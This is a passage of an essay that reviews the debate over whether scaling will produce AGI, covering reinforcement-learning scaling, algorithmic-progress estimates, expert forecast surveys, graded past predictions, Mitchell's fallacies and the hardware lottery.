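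The slope is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, which contain few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scales, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one. Doubling the slope would remove the square root from Ord's rule, so a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of a million times as much.

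The cost of extra reasoning also falls over time. Ord worried that companies would have to pay for it every time someone used a model. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a difficult mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate how capable the cheaper models are.

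Ord's broader forecast, that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, now looks wrong. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro led the Epoch index with about 150 points. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 reached 174. That gain of 24 points equals the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months. In January, the industry analysts Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) attributed major gains to more compute for reinforcement learning.

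The narrower claim, that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, could still be right. Pretraining recovered after Ord wrote, and longer reasoning, which Ord expected to continue, also raises scores. Companies haven't published enough to show how much each cause contributed to the 24 points.

### Whether more agents would help

A company with spare compute can also run many copies of a model at once. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that this will bring dramatic gains in capability. More attempts can raise the chance of solving a problem. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, and if none of them can produce the necessary step, adding more copies doesn't help. Even a successful attempt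 is useful only if someone can recognise it among the failures.

Others expect more from groups of agents, because agents can divide up work and correct each other. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the traditional picture of a single enormous mind almost certainly wrong, and compares AI's development with the major transitions of evolution. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Human institutions show that a group can do more than any of its members, since no single person could design and build an airliner.

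However, people in a company differ in training and experience, while copies of one model don't. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't clearly support swarms either, because most of OpenAI's October results came from a single agent. A fair test would give a group and a single agent the same total compute and compare them on problems that neither can solve quickly. If the group's lead widened as the compute budget grew, Naam's doubts would be hard to maintain.

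### Algorithms that need scale to pay off

Supporters of scaling attribute AI's progress to compute, while advocates of new methods attribute it to ideas. Researchers usually try to measure each contribution by estimating how much of the improvement extra compute explains and crediting the rest to algorithms. Using hundreds of published language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

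Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that factor came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, such as better data, they could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

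They then tested whether some improvements help more as compute grows by training transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier piece. The transformers' loss fell faster than the LSTMs' as compute increased.

Suppose the avoidable loss is aC^−α for the old method and bC^−β for the new one, where C is compute. The gain f is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed for the same loss, so

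b(C/f)^−β = aC^−α, which gives f(C) = k·C^(1−α/β),

where k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is three quarters of β, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, and a budget 10,000 times as large makes the same invention ten times as valuable.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 2023 budgets. They used logarithms to calculate each gain's share because the gains multiply.

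| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Their total and the earlier estimate still differ by a factor of 6.5. They suggest that better data, improvements they didn't count, or errors in their curves could explain the difference.

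The study extrapolates a long way. Its largest transformer had 29 million weights, while Chinchilla had about 2,400 times as many, so a small error in the LSTMs' slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

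If the result is roughly right, though, nobody can divide the credit neatly between compute and ideas. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of algorithmic progress was worth only about a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware. Researchers had to invent the transformer, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained it on a huge scale. An advocate of new methods can point out that one architectural change accounts for 72% of the gain, which conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that most algorithmic progress comes from many small changes. Sutton's supporters can reply that the transformer succeeded because it made better use of computation, as *The Bitter Lesson* would lead us to expect.

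The measured rate of improvement also depends on the comparison. A modern kind of transformer that activates only part of its network for each piece of text appears to improve by 63% a year as budgets grow when it is compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at about a factor of two.

This also complicates Sutskever's argument that good ideas need little compute to test. An idea that works only at scale could look useless in a small experiment, and a researcher without a large budget might discard it.

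*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. A sudden burst of discoveries by AI systems doing AI research would then have limited effect until more chips arrived. The same dependence would make a shortage of money more serious. If investment stopped growing and algorithmic progress ended as a result, only the 1.5-fold yearly gain from hardware would remain, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would take nearly six years instead of 18 months. The actual time would probably fall between these figures, because developers would still have large budgets for trying new ideas.

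### How a slowdown would show up

A single disappointing year on the Epoch index would prove little. GPT-4 stayed at the top for almost a year, and the best score rose by less than three points between March 2023 and May 2024, before reasoning models restored rapid growth. Fable 5.2 is also above the trend, so a slow 2027 might only return the best score to the trend. A slowdown should be easier to detect by November 2028. The trend since 2024 would put the best score at about 195 by then, while growth of 6 points a year from today's record would put it at 186. That difference is larger than the uncertainty in a typical leading model's score, which is about three points either way.

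Researchers would then need to know whether compute had slowed as well. If chip sales grew less than 2.5-fold a year even after the next generation of chips, or no data centre had clearly overtaken Colossus 2 by mid-2028, slower growth in compute could explain the slower progress. If compute kept growing and the index flattened anyway, the returns to scaling would be falling, which would be much stronger evidence against the scaling hypothesis.

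Training runs costing $10 billion or more should help distinguish these cases. Sarma and colleagues consider such runs the most informative test of both questions. A loss well above the level predicted from smaller runs would suggest that data or the method itself had become a limit. For reinforcement learning, outsiders need the kind of chart OpenAI published with o1, but with numbers on the compute axis and results from several fields. If scores still rose only half as steeply with training as with answering time, Ord's estimate would hold, even though the forecast based on it came too early.

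## What experts predict and how past predictions have fared

People who doubt that scaling will produce AGI often cite a survey in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives this as 76% of 475 respondents. But respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 150) chose embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems with bodies. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Of the full 475, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

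The survey question covered all current approaches, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. "Current approaches" could also exclude improvements that supporters of scaling expect. Someone who agrees with Genewein and colleagues that ordinary research can add what today's methods lack could answer "unlikely" and still accept the scaling hypothesis.

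The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The 76% is therefore reasonable evidence of what a mostly academic group believed at that time, but not of what they believe after the puzzles and proofs of 2026. Of those who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. That view became harder to defend a few months later, when OpenAI's language model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary prose, without tools. Henry Kautz, a member of the panel, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, because perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

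### Two dates from one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version 2025) reports a larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than one. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

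The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Other answers conflict in the same way. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents gave a 25% chance that machines would be able to do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

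Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just considered why surgeons are hard to replace may see more obstacles than people asked about "every task" in the abstract.

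Even small changes in wording had large effects. Half the respondents received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach it. The other half received a number of years and estimated the probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves and counted "never" as 100 million years. If 10% of people had said "never", the average probability would have reached 50% only when the average among the rest reached about 56%.

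Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined because he thought many questions assumed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues checked whether non-response had distorted the results and found no large effect, though people in industry were less likely to respond.

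The survey asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by slightly after 2047, about 20 years later than for writing a bestselling novel. The results in OpenAI's October 2026 release, most of which came from a single prompt, appear to meet that description more than two decades early. Researchers had previously been too optimistic. Of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also covered, they expected 15 to take longer in 2023 than they had in 2016.

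### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, said 2047.

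The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The same calculation gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

The panel also made a shorter-term forecast about software tasks. The research organisation METR measures the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Most of the progress expected over eight months had therefore happened in less than three weeks. This doesn't show that the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI is too late by the same proportion, because its definition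 of AGI covers every desk job, and software may be one of the easier ones to automate.

Surveys of people who work on AI risk have a different problem, which is selection bias. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field answered a survey at a meeting on existential security. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The leaders' agreement with each other is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

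### Predictions with a record

Past predictions give us some idea of how much to trust new ones. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent claims and had settled five by September. It counted four as missed and one as correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table includes three of the misses alongside claims by sceptics, among them a remark in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study. It also includes the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) about the arrival of superhuman AI.

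| Date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The US Navy expects the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that can walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious | The perceptron did none of this; the Navy gave no date |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert suspect that adding layers to perceptrons will lead nowhere | Wrong; LLMs are many-layered networks |
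| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton expects deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years | Missed |
| 2021 | AI100: deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end" | It has continued |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus: "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Wrong about capability, partly right about reliability |
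| 2024 | Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2024 | Miles Brundage bets Marcus that AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues: 2027 is the most likely year for AGI | Open |

### Sceptics who said "never"

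The perceptron embarrassed both sides. Frank Rosenblatt's machine multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and answered "yes" if the total passed a threshold. The New York Times reported the Navy's expectations in July 1958. Eleven years later, Minsky and Papert set out mathematically what such a machine could not do. The simplest case is "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, the machine would need

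0 ≤ t, w₁ > t, w₂ > t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The middle two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, and 2t is at least t because t isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

The proof is correct, but it covers only a single layer. We can add one unit, h, that switches on only when both inputs are on. A final unit that outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ − 2h is greater than 0.5 then gets every case right. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but they wrongly guessed that studying such networks would be sterile. They described this guess as an intuitive judgement.

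LeCun made a similar mistake in talks in 2023, arguing that LLMs were bound to fail at long answers. If each piece of text has a probability e of sending the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model gets one piece in a thousand wrong, an answer of 10,000 pieces would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct but assumes a model can't recover from an error. Reasoning models can check a step and try another, and by 2026 they were writing research proofs after the equivalent of hours of thinking.

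The table example failed more simply. LeCun thought no text explained that objects move with the table they are on, so even a "GPT-5000" could not learn it. ChatGPT's first models answered questions about this correctly. This doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that robots need world models learned from video, because answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one. But a single counterexample disproves a prediction that a method will never do something, and critics of LLMs have often chosen examples that the next model could handle.

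Marcus's article is harder to score. Its title suggests that progress was about to stop, but GPT-4 appeared a year later. Marcus argued that deep learning worked best where rough answers were good enough, that it was unreliable when the stakes were high, and that scaling laws might not last. His point about reliability has held up better than the title. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that no leading model met the standard it expects of an employee. Marcus also called for combining neural networks with symbols, which is roughly how Claude and Lean produced the Riemann proof.

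### Optimists who were too early

Optimists have mostly been wrong about dates, and they have tended to treat success on a test as success at a job. Hinton's forecast was about reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with scans that don't resemble the training set. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was closer. His prediction about code did not come true on time, but by late 2026 few people still disputed that AI would eventually write most code.

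Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in forecasts published in March 2025. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. Todd suggests assuming that what they promise in six months will take six to 18 months.

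The Ledger's result points the other way, since four of its five settled forecasts predicted dates that were too early. Both results are compatible with a field that moved faster than most experts expected but slower than its most famous members promised. The Ledger selects the claims that drew the most attention, which are unlikely to come from cautious people, and it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd's comparison includes many people who gave numbers but drew less attention.

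Accuracy about the short term is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about 2025. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply about AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it.

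### How one forecast moved

Many people took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spread the other 65% thinly over the following decades. Their most likely year is 2027, but they think AGI will probably come after 2028.

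A single forecast can cover a very wide range of dates. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. If 2027 passes without it, many readers will think the forecast has failed, even though it put the chance of arrival by then at only 10%.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their predicted dates later, then moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

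Part of the change came from new data. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. If the milestone is ten doublings away, this brings it 15 months closer. But Kokotajlo also lowered the task length a model would need to reach at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. At four months per doubling, this saves about another six months. The lower threshold is a judgement about what the milestone requires, and new measurements of task length can't test it. Kokotajlo published both changes, so readers can at least consider them separately.

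### Why forecasts of AGI are hard to score

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* makes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Graded?"), reports that in the latest round two predictions were correct, five partly correct and three wrong. The report scored 70% if partly correct predictions count as right and 20% if they count as wrong. The last of its nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the report doesn't define AGI.

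A system that does most paid work but doesn't learn from practice would meet RAND's definition but not Google DeepMind's cognitive profile. So in December 2027, Benaich could say the forecast had come true, and a critic could disagree.

People can also change their definitions after making a prediction. When a model passes a sceptic's test, the sceptic may decide that the test never measured intelligence, and a company that has promised AGI may adopt an easier definition of the term. Replacing a test is reasonable when it turns out to have loopholes, but whoever replaces it should still record the original prediction as wrong.

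Sarma and colleagues identify a more basic difficulty, that too few forecasts about AGI have reached their dates for anyone to check how well calibrated forecasters are. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, which takes many events to establish. For each event, we can score a forecast as

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave AGI by 2027 a 90% chance would score 0.81 if it failed to arrive, while someone who gave it 10% would score 0.01. One such result could be luck. A hundred would be convincing, but AGI can arrive only once, so forecasters have to be scored on smaller events along the way. Sarma and colleagues also note that definitions aren't the whole problem, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different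 conclusions.

The bet between Marcus and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, avoids some of these problems. It has a deadline and a list of ten tasks that both men accepted in advance, and nobody has to define AGI. Some tasks look close to settled, including converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. But three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, so even if it manages the other seven, the bet will depend on whether someone thinks its work deserves a prize.

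## Calls for openness and humility in AI research, and the replies

Failed forecasts are one reason critics want AI researchers to change how they work. These critics ask researchers to claim no more than the evidence supports, to keep pursuing several approaches and to disclose how they got their results. Someone can accept any one of these demands without accepting the others.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

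*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts earlier collapses of confidence in AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s after very negative official reviews in Britain and the United States. In 1984, during the next boom, the researcher Drew McDermott imagined funding collapsing five years later because autonomous vehicles had failed to appear, and a slump did begin at about that time. When Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of job applications.

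Mitchell traces the overconfidence partly to four fallacies. One is treating success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described its Watson system in similar terms. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

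In Dreyfus's analogy, a monkey gets closer to the Moon by climbing taller trees, but its progress stops at the top of the tallest one. He uses this to argue that a rising score doesn't show that the same method can reach the goal. The argument applies to any capability index.

The comparison fits Deep Blue well, because its method led to little outside chess, but it fits language models less well. Mitchell's examples include a description of GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence, but developers have since extended GPT-3's method to models that prove open theorems and learn unfamiliar games. It is still unclear whether further extensions will let models keep learning after release. People who favour other methods also risk committing the fallacy. A robot arm that moves unfamiliar objects after training on 62 hours of robot data may be a first step towards human-level AI, or it may not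 lead there.

Another fallacy is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. DeepMind researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for an AI system. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this mismatch to evolution, which had about a billion years to develop perception and movement, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top.

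Events since 2021 partly support this. In 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while robots that plan with world models could still manage only short, specific tasks. But in two of Mitchell's examples, the difficulty delayed the technology without preventing it. Mitchell listed conversation among the things people do easily and machines find hardest, and LLMs now converse fluently. Self-driving cars, Mitchell's opening example, missed every date that companies had set for 2020, yet Waymo's robotaxis have now driven more than 200 million miles.

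Mitchell takes the next fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from a 1976 article by McDermott. If a programmer names part of a program UNDERSTAND, people, including the programmer, may believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Benchmark names can mislead in the same way. After models beat human scores on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", one headline said that a Microsoft model had outperformed people in understanding language.

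This warning still applies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku "explained" how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method, which it hadn't used. But evidence can justify such words. Researchers altered the Othello network's internal board and saw its moves change to match, which was good evidence that it represented the board. Dismissive names such as "parrot" need evidence too, because they also assume an answer to whether a model understands.

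The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton once suggested that machines would probably need trillions of connections, like the brain's, to understand documents at a human level, and he trusted hardware engineers to supply them. Mitchell objects that human thought depends on the body, emotions and social life, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can exist separately from them.

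This part of the argument has held up worst, because systems without bodies now do research mathematics. They may have learned indirectly, from text, some of what people learn by having bodies, but that was enough for mathematics. According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, agents that act in the world can test their ideas about cause and effect, but a body isn't strictly necessary for this. Of the survey respondents who answered questions on the subject, 75% thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, and they could be right about robots even if mathematics doesn't require a body.

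### Humility on both sides

Many researchers share Mitchell's concern about exaggeration. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report that Rodney Brooks chaired, reports the views of the 36% of respondents (about 170 people) who chose this theme. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. The question about research asked *how* the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was. People who choose to answer questions about hype are also more likely to be worried about it.

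Sceptics have been overconfident too. The claim that a method will never work needs as much support as the claim that it will work by 2027. LeCun's claim that no text-only model could learn what happens to an object on a moving table lacked that support. Van Rooij and Guest's claim that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI also lacks it, because it relies on a proof with a serious gap.

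Sutton's essay also calls for humility, in this case about how well designers understand the mind. Mitchell unintentionally gives Sutton a good argument by quoting Marvin Minsky's remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". If people can't observe how they recognise a face or follow a conversation, they are unlikely to write a program that correctly describes the process.

Mitchell concludes instead that researchers should study minds more carefully, starting with infants. She compares current AI to alchemy, an analogy that the AI researcher Terry Winograd used in 1977. Winograd added that alchemists' practical experience supplied the data from which chemists later built a theory. A supporter of scaling can accept the comparison and argue that the field should keep experimenting for now. But doubt about designers' knowledge doesn't justify confidence in scaling, because a researcher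 who doesn't know how minds work also doesn't know whether a larger network will acquire everything a mind needs.

### The hardware lottery

Critics also want the field to be more open to rival approaches, because a method can win for reasons other than merit. The title of Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) refers to cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

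Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, but the field took more than two decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and repeatedly wait for data from memory, while a network needs huge numbers of multiplications that could be done at the same time. Graphics chips, made for video games, could do this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

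Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. This probably also added to symbolic AI's popularity.

Neural networks now have the advantage, and Hooker thinks that specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything else. Google researchers proposed capsule networks in 2017 to correct the trouble convolutional networks have recognising rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that make other networks fast. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore train only a much smaller capsule network than a conventional one, and comparing the two will make capsules look worse than they may be.

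Seol (2026), an independent researcher, applies the argument to transformers in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Seol thinks they became the standard because they suited graphics chips, and that the field "mistook convenience for a discovery about intelligence". That can't be the whole explanation, because transformers still improved faster than LSTMs when Gundlach and colleagues counted calculations instead of hours on a chip. But transformers have had years of tuning, which an approach that runs slowly on current chips never gets.

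*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on whatever existing machines do well, as happened with deep learning after 2012. But chip designers may then optimise for transformers and leave other methods, such as generating text by diffusion, without efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to produce them. But Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and a chip pays off only if people keep using it for more than three years.

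### Measuring whether research has narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure how varied the field was. They took 1.84 million papers from a large online archive, picked out those about AI, and had an algorithm sort the words in their summaries into several hundred topics. One of their three measures of diversity is

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

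where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those topics, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper are far apart. Suppose a field has two topics at a distance of 0.4. If each has half the research, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If one grows to 90%, D falls to about 0.07, although nobody has abandoned either topic.

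On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from about 2017. Papers with an author at a company were less diverse than other papers on all three measures. They also received about twice as many citations, even after Klinger and colleagues allowed for each paper's topic, its year and the number of institutions involved. Companies might therefore be shifting the whole field towards their own interests, though the study can't show that they caused the change.

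The evidence from comparing individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues made 18 estimates of whether companies' research was narrower than that of other institutions with a similar number of papers, and only five were statistically significant in that direction. Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Leading universities seem to have converged on much the same subjects as companies.

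The study ends in 2020, and language models have since become far more prominent. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), papers on large language models at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rose from five in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some of this growth may be older work under a new name, and a paper on language models can also be about adding memory or symbols to them.

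Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured the distance between the vocabularies of pairs of papers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). If two papers each use two terms equally often and share one of them, the distance is about 0.71. Across computer science, the average distance fell almost in a straight line from 2015 to 2025. The decline began well before ChatGPT, so LLMs didn't start it, and it has slowed slightly since 2021.

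But similar vocabulary doesn't always mean similar ideas. Bekkerman and colleagues also found an apparent narrowing in biomedicine, but most of it disappeared once they removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licensing and authors' roles. They attribute the decline in computer science to a real concentration on deep learning and generative AI. Computer science papers have also adopted a more standard structure, which could explain a small part of the decline.

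### Is convergence a mistake?

Supporters of scaling can reply that researchers converge on what works, and that chemists don't keep studying alchemy for the sake of diversity. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variety they measured may be inertia among academics who lack the skills or equipment for newer methods. They also note that measures based on shares can miss growth. If a rival approach goes from 10% of 1,000 papers to 4% of 10,000, the number of papers on it quadruples even though its share falls by more than half.

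Large companies and their investors also fund alternatives. Meta developed LeCun's JEPA, Google DeepMind builds world models, and Silver's company has raised more than $1 billion to develop AI without human data. These examples weaken the claim that rival ideas can't get funding, though ideas without a famous advocate may still be hard to fund.

But researchers can converge on a method that isn't the best, because each researcher's incentives differ from the field's. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between the leading technology and a weaker alternative. Someone may spend 20 years working on the alternative, and if it finally succeeds, everyone else can use it. Too few people therefore work on it, even if everyone judges its chances correctly. The people who kept working on neural networks in the 1990s were in this position.

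The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computing researchers plan new directions, makes a similar case for public funding. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) argue that a dominant approach always looks final. Its early supporters emphasise what it can do, other researchers are busy using it, and its successor becomes obvious only afterwards. They want funding both for today's methods and for alternatives, and they describe six:

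- neurosymbolic AI
- chips that imitate neurons
- AI with a body
- groups of agents
- systems designed around human teamwork
- quantum AI

Panellists at a Computing Community Consortium (2025) discussion of the paper agreed that universities and government must play a central part. AAAI (2025) likewise told the American government that basic research funding should support many approaches, "not just the most prominent or popular".

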